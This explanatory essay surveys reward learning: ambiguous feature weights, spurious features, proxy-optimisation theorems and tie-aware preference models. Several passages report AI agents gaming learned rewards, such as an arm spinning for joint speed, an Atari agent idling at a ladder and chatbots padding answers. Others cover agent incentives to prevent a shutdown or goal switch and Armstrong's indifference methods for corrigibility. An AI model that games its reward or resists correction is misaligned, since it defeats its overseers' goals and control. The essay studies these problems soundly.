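# Learning what overseers do not care about as a route to safer objectives

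## Learned objectives and the features they depend on

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from people's behaviour or judgements, rather than having an engineer specify it. The goal is expressed as a reward function, a rule that scores each situation or answer, and training pushes the system towards whatever scores highly. The rule scores movements and their results for a robot, and text for a chatbot. The overseer is the person or group whose judgements train or direct the system.

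Engineers can write a reward function by hand when success is easy to define, as in chess, but this is harder for everyday tasks. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, tries not to change lanes too often and may slightly prefer the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they doubted that they could specify how much weight to give each of these factors. They proposed that a system infer the trade-offs by watching a good driver.

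### Features and weights

The items on the driver's list are features, meaning measurable aspects of a situation or an answer. The simplest kind of reward function multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. Most of the robotics work on reward learning starts from this form, and a small invented example shows all of its parts. A robot carries a cup of coffee across a room. Three features describe any path it might take: the minutes taken, whether the carpet ends up soiled (1 if so, 0 if not) and whether a vase ends up broken (again 1 or 0). The score of a path is then

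R = (minute weight × minutes) + (carpet weight × carpet soiled) + (vase weight × vase broken)

A negative weight lowers the score as a feature increases, and a positive weight raises it. With a weight of zero, changing the feature alone does not change the score. This invariance is the formal counterpart of an overseer who does not care about the feature. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) built the simulated overseers in *Masked IRL* this way. A robot arm hands over a mug, five features describe its motion (such as the distance from a laptop and the tilt of the mug), and each overseer gives each feature a weight of plus one, minus one or zero. There are 242 possible sets of preferences, leaving out the overseer who cares about none of the features.

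Real tasks have far more than five features, and Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that for most tasks no designer could list every relevant feature in advance. The usual alternative is a neural network that takes in raw sensor readings or text and forms its own features during training. When such a network learns its scores from human judgements, practitioners call it a reward model. Nobody can read the features' weights off a list, but some aspects of the input still change the score and others do not. A drawback of this flexibility is that many more functions can fit the same data.

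### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

In inverse reinforcement learning, the overseer performs the task and the system looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour a good choice. Few people act perfectly, so most versions assume only that a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. In the other common method, the overseer picks the better of two paths. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both methods as the same kind of evidence, because a person giving a demonstration is implicitly choosing among all the paths open to them, just as a person answering a comparison chooses between the two shown.

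For comparisons the standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(overseer prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's score is 3 points higher, the model predicts that the overseer picks A about 95 times in 100. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to large neural networks, compares it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

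In this procedure, the system tries things out, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says the two can't be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program drops pairs that the person could not compare. The program adjusts the reward function until its predicted probabilities fit the answers as closely as possible, while the system trains against the current version of that function. About an hour of such answers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function.

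### Why the data leave the weights open

Suppose the cup-carrying robot has two paths. Path A takes 5 minutes and soils the carpet. Path B takes 8 minutes and leaves the carpet clean. The overseer prefers A, and does so consistently enough that the difference in score comes to 3. The natural reading is that the overseer wants the coffee soon and does not mind about the carpet. At least two other readings fit exactly as well:

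| Minute weight | Carpet weight | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Prediction for two 5-minute paths, one of which soils the carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −5 | −8 | 3 | A tie |
| 0 | +3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | The soiling path wins |
| −2 | −3 | −13 | −16 | 3 | The clean path wins |

The second row describes someone who does not mind waiting and enjoys a dirty carpet. The third describes someone who dislikes a dirty carpet, but dislikes three more minutes of waiting even more. The three rows are points on the line where the carpet weight equals three plus three times the minute weight, and any pair of weights on that line fits. Asking about A and B again, even a thousand times, would leave the robot with the same line of possible weights.

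A single tie can settle the carpet weight. Suppose the overseer compares two 5-minute paths that differ only in whether they soil the carpet, as in the last column, and judges them equally good. Under the model, a carpet weight of +3 gives the soiling path a 95% chance of being preferred, and a weight of −3 gives it a 5% chance. Only a weight of zero predicts an even split. That leaves only the first row, where the minute weight is −1. This inference assumes that the tie reflects indifference, but a tie can have other causes.

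The tie is so informative because nothing else differs between the two paths. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same principle to a different kind of feedback. When a person pushes a robot's arm to correct its course, many features change at once, and the robot has to guess which of them the person had in mind. If the person instead moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, only the object can explain the correction.

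Demonstrations have the same weakness as the comparison of A and B. Bobu and Wiggert's team describe a person who guides a robot arm so that a cup stays away from a laptop. From that single run, the robot could also conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths in general. A reward function that gives every situation the same score is consistent with any demonstration, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still has to add constraints to exclude it. Researchers have known about the problem from the start. Ng and Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) by characterising the set of reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal.

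*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data, but this ambiguity matters only if they lead to different outcomes in use. In a room that offers only A and B, the robot takes path A under all three reward functions in the table. In a second room, a clean path takes 4 minutes and a soiling path takes 8. The first function scores these −4 and −8, so the robot takes the clean one. The second scores them 0 and 3, so the robot chooses the slower path in order to dirty the carpet.

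### The feature that never varied

A, B and the two 5-minute paths all leave the vase intact, so the vase weight is always multiplied by zero. It could be −1,000 or +1,000 without changing any prediction. Jeon, Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a robot that crosses a small grid with a rug in it. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it gives information about the rug, but because both paths reach the goal, it gives no information about whether reaching the goal is worth anything.

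*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a more dramatic example. An engineer named Alice expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt tracks, so she writes a reward function that sends it quickly to its target while avoiding the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, so if it takes the function literally, it drives straight in. The paper argues that the omission is no evidence about how she wants the robot to treat lava. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free world she had in mind, so the robot should treat the two as equally likely, whichever one she wrote.

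A program that fits weights must still return some number for the vase, and a program that favours small weights will return zero. The robot then has a weight of zero for both the carpet and the vase, though only the carpet's is based on an answer from the overseer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) distinguishes such cases by recording how certain each weight is as well as its value. The paper's robot sorts features into those its training data covered well, those that matter but that the data covered poorly, and those irrelevant to the task. It starts with a best guess of zero for both the poorly covered and the irrelevant features. It is confident in that guess for the irrelevant features but treats every value as equally plausible for the poorly covered ones, so it asks the overseer about those. The sorting is itself partly a guess, because a language model, rather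 than the overseer, judges which features are irrelevant, using a description of the task.

### Two kinds of error

A learned reward function can go wrong by responding to something that does not matter. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, even though they gave a reward model more than 52,000 comparisons, computed from a known true reward function, and all the information it needed to recover that function. In one task, a simulated arm must touch a target, and the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort spent. The reward model predicted 96.6 per cent of unseen comparisons correctly, but an arm trained on it reached the target 10 per cent of the time, against 83 per cent for an arm trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin because the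 learned reward rose with the speed of a joint, which had no bearing on the true reward. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs.

Joint speed was a spurious feature, meaning that it correlated with good ratings in the training data but was not a reason for them. High accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal the problem, because those comparisons came from the same source and contained the same correlation. A second task in the paper, in which a robot feeds a patient, failed in a slightly different way. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned that further in that direction is better, so it gave the highest score to a spoon behind the patient's head. Unlike joint speed, the spoon's position does matter to the task, but the model learned the wrong rule for it.

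The same can happen with language models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a short critique of two answers before choosing one. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the human critic and the reward model both choose the first answer. The human chooses it because the second contains historical errors, but the model's critique describes both as factually correct and gives the first one's structure as the reason for choosing it. Training that checks only the choice would still give the model full reward. Across several strong models, between 20 and 30 per cent of correct choices came with a flawed critique. This is indirect evidence about features, since a written critique may not reveal what drove a choice, but it does show that a preference alone reveals little about the reasons behind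 it.

The opposite error is to ignore something that does matter, such as the vase, the lava, or any other consideration that the training data never tested. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) puts two requirements first in its list, that a robot's representation of a task include every aspect relevant to the human and that it leave out the rest. These requirements are in tension. In the paper's formula, one term penalises the robot for failing to recover what the human attends to, another penalises it for every extra dimension it keeps, and the designer has to decide how to weight them. Dropping more features makes a robot less likely to pursue irrelevant ones, such as joint speed, but more likely to ignore relevant ones, such as the vase.

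Learning a safer objective would be easier with evidence about which particular features can be dropped and which must stay. Most feedback is about what people want, but people also give indifference signals, meaning any evidence that they do not mind how a feature turns out. For example, they may call two options equally good, give permission, explain a choice without mentioning a feature such as the carpet, or leave a room in a certain state. The remaining question is whether a system can learn from these signals what to ignore, and whether its objective would be safer as a result.

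Not caring about a feature and not noticing it can look identical in a demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup level and avoiding collisions, and the distance to the laptop varies from one run to the next. The paper's model of the demonstrator multiplies each feature's weight, which represents how much the person cares about it, by the attention the person paid to it. The product is zero if either number is zero. A person who does not care about the laptop therefore leaves the same record as one who cares a good deal but was too busy to attend to it, and the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations alone which person it watched.

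## What an agent does with a feature its objective ignores

Suppose the cup-carrying robot gives the vase a weight of zero, either because the overseer gave it evidence for that weight or because nobody mentioned vases. The robot then has no reason to avoid breaking the vase, though people might expect a robot that doesn't care about the vase to leave it alone.

### Three meanings of "does not care"

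The phrase can refer to three properties. The first is invariance, which means that breaking the vase does not in itself change the score. The second is permission, which means that the overseer allows the robot to break the vase. The third is the absence of an incentive, which means that the robot cannot raise its score by doing something to the vase.

An objective that is invariant to a feature can still give an agent an incentive to change that feature. Suppose the vase stands in a narrow doorway, and the robot's score is minus the number of minutes it takes. Going around through the kitchen takes 8 minutes, while pushing straight through takes 5 and knocks the vase over. The scores are −8 and −5, so the robot breaks the vase, even though nobody gave it permission and its score doesn't depend on the vase.

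Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) defined this kind of incentive precisely in *Agent Incentives*. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it could reach a different score by also setting that variable independently. They draw arrows from causes to effects and prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the score. In the doorway example, the chain runs from the robot's choice to the vase, then to the minutes taken. Their example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. Posts affect users' opinions, which affect clicks, so the system can gain by making those opinions more predictable, even though its score doesn't include them.

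If the vase is instead on a shelf beside the doorway, the robot hits it with its elbow on the way past and breaks it. This happens even though the robot has no incentive to influence the vase, since an empty shelf would not make the trip any faster.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) studied both situations in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. In their first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path beside a river. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but the agent must first push the person into the water, which carries no penalty, so an ordinary agent does it. Farquhar and colleagues propose scoring each action as though the person stayed put. The short path then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short path.

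Their second experiment simulated a recommender whose users grow fonder of whatever they see. Removing the incentive to shape users' tastes slowed the drift in those tastes but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a feature safe only if the feature is "stable", meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it, which is not true of the vase on the shelf.

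Permission is also distinct from invariance. An overseer may let the robot break the vase in an emergency and still prefer it whole, and a robot's objective may give the vase zero weight by default even though no one has permitted the robot to break it. Ties and permissions are evidence about the overseer's attitude, so they can justify a weight of zero or a freedom to act, but they don't change the arrows in the diagram.

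### Armstrong's indifference methods

AI safety researchers also use "indifference" for a property that overseers deliberately build into an agent. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) collects ways of adjusting an agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing some event, such as people switching it off or changing its goal. The agent should be indifferent to the event in this sense, but its overseers care a great deal about it.

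Suppose a robot expects 10 more points if it carries on with its task and 2 if someone switches it to a different one. It would then gain 8 points by preventing the switch. One of Armstrong's methods gives the robot a corrective reward of 8 when the switch happens, so that it expects 10 either way. Until then, it works at its first task as if no switch were coming.

Another method makes an agent obey a button without trying to influence the person who presses it. One random physical event has a tiny chance of pressing the button by itself, and another has a tiny chance of blocking a press. The agent's rewards count only if one of these events happens. An agent that sees a pressed button can rule out a block, so it pursues the goal that goes with pressing. It gains nothing by persuading the person, because the person has no effect on the random events. However, the agent spends part of its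 effort preparing for the case where someone tries to press the button and fails. A third technique makes an agent act as though an event could never happen, by giving it the same reward whatever it does if the event happens. Armstrong compares this to a gambler whose losses don't count if a coin lands heads, and who will therefore bet on tails at any odds.

An agent that is exactly indifferent to the switch has no reason to protect the arrangement that makes it indifferent. Armstrong points out that it would accept deleting itself and handing over to a new agent that pursues the old goal with no correction. Giving the agent a small stake in its later reward makes it favour keeping the arrangement, but can distort what it does before the switch. Nate Soares and colleagues, who posed the shutdown problem in 2015, asked for more than indifference. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists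 their requirements, which include making sure that any new agents the system creates also accept correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) quotes another, a tendency to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break.

### When features compete for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows that the vase in the doorway is one case of a much more general problem. In the paper's model, a person values several features of the world, called attributes, and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them up. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot receives a proxy, an objective that stands in for the person's true utility but leaves out at least one attribute. The proxy increases with every attribute it includes, and the robot keeps improving the proxy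 for as long as it can.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. For the proof, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it a little would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and the robot could use them to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state was not final.

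The argument depends on the attributes sharing a constraint. If lowering an attribute freed no resources for the others, the robot would have no reason to lower it, which is why a vase in another room is fairly safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a recommender with four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being) that compete for users' limited attention. When the proxy includes only the first two, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens when the proxy includes any other pair.

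A smaller example, invented here, makes the loss easy to calculate. A household robot has 10 hours a week to divide between cooking, s1, and looking after the garden, s2. Each must get at least 0.1 hours. The owner's true utility is

U = ln(s1) + ln(s2)

The logarithms make each extra hour worth less than the one before. At (5, 5) utility is 3.22, the highest possible. A robot that maximises cooking alone ends at (9.9, 0.1), where utility is −0.01, a loss of 3.23. If the owner did not care about the garden, utility would be ln(s1), and moving from (5, 5) to (9.9, 0.1) would raise it by 0.68.

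The two figures depend heavily on how far the robot goes:

| Robot moves from (5, 5) to | Loss if the garden matters | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| (8, 2) | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| (9.9, 0.1) | 3.23 | 0.68 |
| (9.999, 0.001), if the minimum were that low | 7.82 | 0.69 |

The gain from spending more time on cooking can never exceed 0.69, because there are only 10 hours to spend, but the potential loss grows without limit as the garden's share approaches zero. Taking a little time from the garden is still a good bet, even if the garden might matter. The robot should therefore be more certain of the owner's indifference before making a larger shift.

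Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* about powerful systems with a fixed and slightly wrong objective. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from the system's competence. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something of value.

### Does minimising an omitted feature do harm?

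Theorem 1 concerns where the omitted attributes end up, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this outcome may not be bad. They then prove that the losses can become arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, the lowest possible value of some omitted attribute is low enough.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the lowest values may not be that low in practice. In one example, happiness and beauty compete for resources, true utility is their sum, and the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 3, optimising the proxy lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25, so the person is better off with the wrong objective than with no robot. Neth also objects that the first condition excludes any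 utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

Neth's replacement condition is easier to check. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees that optimising the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start. The household robot meets the condition at (5, 5), since no amount of cooking makes up for a garden that gets 0.1 hours. If the owner is indifferent to the garden, the condition fails, because neglecting the garden doesn't make the owner worse off. Evidence that a person is indifferent to a feature therefore helps determine whether omitting it does harm.

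Adding the missing feature to the objective does not always solve the problem. With the proxy s1 + 0.9 × s2, the household robot values the garden almost as much as cooking. But the proxy is 9.5 at (5, 5) and 9.99 at (9.9, 0.1), so the robot neglects the garden exactly as before. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the range of possible states is bounded, then for any state in which one attribute can rise only if another falls, some proxy that increases with every attribute will drive the world to that state. In the paper's restaurant example, an agent that values both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction can end up sacrificing satisfaction completely. The paper leaves open how often training would produce such a proxy.

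### Holding features fixed and updating the objective

The simplest remedy in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is to hold every omitted attribute at its present value. Any improvement in the proxy is then a real improvement, because nothing else has changed. From (3, 5), the household robot could use the two spare hours for cooking, gain 0.51 and stop. From (5, 5), it could not move. If the owner did not care about the garden, the robot would miss a gain of 0.68, and a signal of the owner's indifference would be useful because it would let the robot make that gain. The remedy is also hard to carry out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit, because the robot has to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Penalties on side effects are an attempt to approximate this remedy.

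Their other remedy is for the person to keep changing the proxy. At (2, 8) an extra hour of cooking is worth about four times as much as an extra hour in the garden, so a proxy that counts only cooking raises utility from 2.77 to 3.22 as the robot approaches (5, 5). Beyond that point the proxy lowers utility, and the person must replace it or stop the robot. The guarantee holds only if the robot wastes no resources, moves slowly compared with the person's reactions and does not obstruct changes to the proxy. If the robot might destroy resources for a tiny gain in the proxy, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately.

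Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. The person repeatedly picks the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the robot trades those off while holding the rest fixed. In the model, this converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that people use proxies because they cannot. Neth suggests the more modest policy of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. That would work for the hours in a week, because the owner can reassign them, but it would not repair a vase the robot had already broken.

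### Rewarding something that is only a means

The opposite error, rewarding a feature that does not matter in itself, can be just as serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability of success. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is -1. From there it can move on to the goal, which gives a large reward, and then return to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

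Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1. Under this function, moving on earns about 1.03 points per step and staying put earns 5, so the agent stays in the intermediate state forever. It never reaches the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any learned reward for the intermediate state above 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the goal's value, has the same effect.

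Human feedback can easily introduce this mistake. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A person comparing two short clips of a robot may likewise favour the one that seems to be heading for success. The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also count what they expect to happen next, the method can learn a reward for promising positions rather than for results. In the three-state example, an agent trained on such a reward never moves on.

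Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key, but the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the learned function kept rewarding it for being there. The theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

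### When each error costs more

In the doorway example, a robot that wrongly ignores the vase breaks it permanently. If the robot protects the vase unnecessarily, each trip takes three minutes longer, but the overseer can end the delay at any time by telling it not to worry about the vase. The robot should therefore need good evidence before it treats the vase as irrelevant, unless the vase is worth very little or the trip is very urgent.

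Wrongly rewarding a text's length usually does more harm than wrongly ignoring it. Suppose a chatbot's overseers like thorough answers, and its reward model learns to reward length itself. The chatbot can always add another paragraph, whereas a better answer may be hard to find, so it may pad its answers instead of improving them. If the reward model wrongly ignores length, some answers will be longer or shorter than the reader would like, but the reader can see this immediately and ask for another version.

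An objective that ignores length can still lead to long answers. If extra paragraphs sometimes include a correct point, a chatbot scored only on correctness has an incentive to write more, just as the robot had an incentive to push through the doorway. How much the extra length matters also depends on the reader, since someone following first-aid instructions may not have time to ask for a shorter version.

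## Ties and answers of no preference

A tie is the most direct sign of indifference, but many training methods make poor use of it. The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, because the probabilities of "A is better" and "B is better" already add up to one. Engineers therefore count a tie as half a vote for each option, as Christiano and colleagues did, or discard it, or never offer it as an answer.

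### Two formulas for a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to cover ties decades before anyone trained a reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two of these extensions. Below, d is the score gap, R(A) − R(B).

Rao and Kupper (1967) had in mind judges whose senses are too dull to pick up a small difference. Such a judge perceives the gap with some random error and reports a preference only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold, α:

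P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − α))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−d − α))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

Davidson (1970) gave the tie a term of its own, which competes with the terms for A and B:

P(tie) = 2ν × e^((R(A) + R(B))/2) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B) + 2ν × e^((R(A) + R(B))/2))

The probability that A wins has the same denominator, with e^R(A) as the numerator. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Among people who do choose, the odds of A against B are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, whereas under Rao and Kupper's threshold the weaker option loses proportionally more votes to ties.

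Chen and colleagues assume that two equally good options tie half the time, which requires α = 1.10 and ν = 1. The chance of a tie then falls as the gap grows:

| Gap in score | Chance of a tie, Rao-Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 3 | 11% | 30% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 9% |

The robot's confidence that the carpet doesn't matter depends heavily on which formula its designer picked. In the earlier example, the answer was a tie between two 5-minute paths, one of which soils the carpet. Under Rao and Kupper's formula, that answer has a 50% chance if the carpet weight is zero and an 11% chance if it is −3, so it favours zero by 4.4 to 1. Under Davidson's formula, it favours zero by only 1.7 to 1. Ten independent ties would bring the odds to about 2.7 million to 1 under Rao and Kupper's formula, but only about 175 to 1 under Davidson's.

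Both formulas also handle identical options poorly. An overseer who sees the same path twice should call a tie almost every time. Rao and Kupper's formula gives a 98% chance of a tie when α is about 4.6, but then two paths that are 3 points apart would also tie 83% of the time. A single threshold can't describe an overseer who reliably recognises identical paths and also reliably notices moderate differences.

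### Ties in robot learning

A robot that chooses its own questions can run into ties by accident. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. The obvious question splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but the person can't see the difference. A popular method at the time chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. The paper proves that this method gives its top rating to a question with two identical options.

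They chose questions by a different measure, which accounts for how confidently the person can answer, and added an "About Equal" option based on Rao and Kupper's formula. In simulations with 100 different reward functions, offering the option reduced wrong answers. They also tested whether the robot learned anything from the "About Equal" answers by comparing using them with discarding them. Using them sped up learning in three of four tasks (driving, tossing an object and reaching past obstacles) and made very little difference in the fourth. Their experiments with real people did not offer the option, so the evidence for its benefit comes only from simulated overseers.

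Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, use ties more directly. When the overseer calls two clips equal, their method penalises the reward model by the square of the difference between its scores for them. They added this penalty to four existing methods and tested each on ten simulated movement tasks. Average performance rose by 27 per cent across eight of the tasks. It improved far more on the other two, where clear preferences were scarce. One of these requires steering a ball to a target, and any clip in which the ball misses earns a true reward of zero. Fewer than 5 per cent of the answers on this task were clear preferences, and the original methods scored about 1 point. With the penalty, they averaged between 165 and 718, compared with 897 for an agent trained on the true reward.

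In these experiments, a program acted as the overseer and reported a tie whenever the true rewards were close, so every tie had the meaning the method assumed.

Other work on robots uses ties mainly to avoid getting more of them. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) teach four-legged robots to walk. They train a second network on the pairs that people could not rank, and use it to steer later questions towards pairs that people can rank. *CLARIFY* (2025) uses ambiguous answers to learn which behaviours resemble each other, and then asks about pairs that are easier to tell apart. Both methods save the overseer's time if the goal is to learn what they want, but leave the robot with fewer ties from which to learn what they don't mind.

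### Ties in language models

Language-model developers often discard near-ties. Llama 3's developers, according to Chen and colleagues, kept only pairs where one answer was better or significantly better than the other. Some datasets instead make people choose. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) study how this affects a reward model, assuming that people follow Rao and Kupper's formula and pick either answer with equal probability when they have to break a tie. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind still ranks answers correctly but underestimates the gaps between them. With α = 1.10, it estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.77 and a gap of 3 as 2.54.

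With limited data, forced choices can also suggest preferences that nobody has. Suppose ten tied pairs each contain a longer and a shorter answer. If people choose at random, they will pick the longer answer at least eight times in about 5 per cent of such sets, and a reward model trained on one of those sets could learn to favour length. If people instead break ties by choosing the longer answer, collecting more data will not remove the bias.

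Chen and colleagues tested ties in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it is under the trained model than under a reference copy from before training. Tied answers should have equal scores, so training should multiply their probabilities by the same factor. If one answer was three times as likely as the other before training, it should still be three times as likely afterwards.

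For each sentence in a translation dataset, the researchers sampled 32 translations and rated them with an automatic quality measure. They treated the best and worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest ratings as a tie. Ordinary DPO, which had to treat the slightly higher-rated translation in each tied pair as the winner, performed worse when these pairs were added to the training data. With either tie formula, the model performed about as well as one trained only on clear preferences and stayed closer to the reference copy.

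The effect on new tied pairs was larger. In one setting, ordinary DPO, trained only on clear preferences, identified 33 per cent of ties and the Rao-Kupper version identified 72 per cent, although the Rao-Kupper version was less accurate on clear preferences (75 per cent against 87). The average score gap on tied pairs was close to zero for both models, but the standard deviation was 13.2 for ordinary DPO and 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. Ordinary DPO had learned strong preferences between translations of nearly equal quality, some in one direction and some in the other. Part of the improvement comes from scores shrinking overall, since the average gap on clear preferences also fell, from 8.2 to 2.9.

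*Reward Lightning* (2026) reports the same problem in video generation, where plain Bradley-Terry reward models often give tied pairs sizeably different scores, and adopts a tie-aware model to bring those gaps close to zero. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes questions with several correct answers. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model can therefore do well even if it slightly prefers some equally good answers to others.

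None of these results shows how well ties from real users would work. The tied translations came from an automatic measure, and Liu, Ge and Zhu had language models label their ties. Language models are a doubtful substitute for real users, since GPT-4.1 called ties on only 4.25 per cent of single-turn questions in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025).

Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing answers from two anonymous language models, often declare a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets from the site in which 30 to 40 per cent of comparisons were draws. The usual rating systems treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally capable. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating the ratings, predictions of later results improved by an average of 0.5 to 3 per cent, depending on the rating system. Draws were 37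 per cent more likely than usual on the easiest questions and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones, but they were almost unrelated to how close the models' ratings were.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a stronger connection between ties and how closely matched the models are. The median tie rate was 11.4 per cent across pairs of models with plenty of data, and 21.1 per cent among closely matched pairs. That analysis averages over many questions for each pair, which removes much of the variation between questions that Tang and colleagues found. A tie on an easy question may be good evidence that the two answers are equal, but it is poor evidence about anything more general, such as the ability of the models or the features of their answers.

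### When two features cancel out

Suppose path A takes 5 minutes and leaves a door open, while path B takes 8 minutes and leaves it closed. The overseer loses 1 point for every minute and 3 points for an open door. Both paths score −8, so the overseer calls a tie, even though both time and the door matter to the overseer.

The robot can learn from this tie that the door weight is three times the minute weight. Minute and door weights of −1 and −3 satisfy this, as do −2 and −6, or 0 and 0. The squared penalty in *Multi-Type Preference Learning* would do no harm here, because the total scores are equal. It would be a mistake to infer from the tie that the door is irrelevant and train the robot to ignore it.

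As with the carpet, the robot should ask about two 5-minute paths that differ only in the door. This overseer will prefer the closed door, which rules out a weight of zero. Bıyık and colleagues tried a version of this approach for a different reason, adding a term that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than any other so that questions would be easier to interpret. Such pairs are easy to build when a designer has listed the features, but harder to build for text, where a longer answer usually also says something more.

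Even when two options differ in only one feature, a tie gives little information about that feature's weight unless the difference is large enough. Suppose the overseer makes no random errors and reports only differences of more than 1.1 points. If a 5-minute path ties with one that takes 6 seconds longer, the weight per minute could be anywhere between −11 and 11. A tie between paths that differ by 30 minutes would put the weight within 0.04 of zero. A carpet is either soiled or clean, so the robot can't increase the difference for a single carpet, but it could ask about soiling ten carpets.

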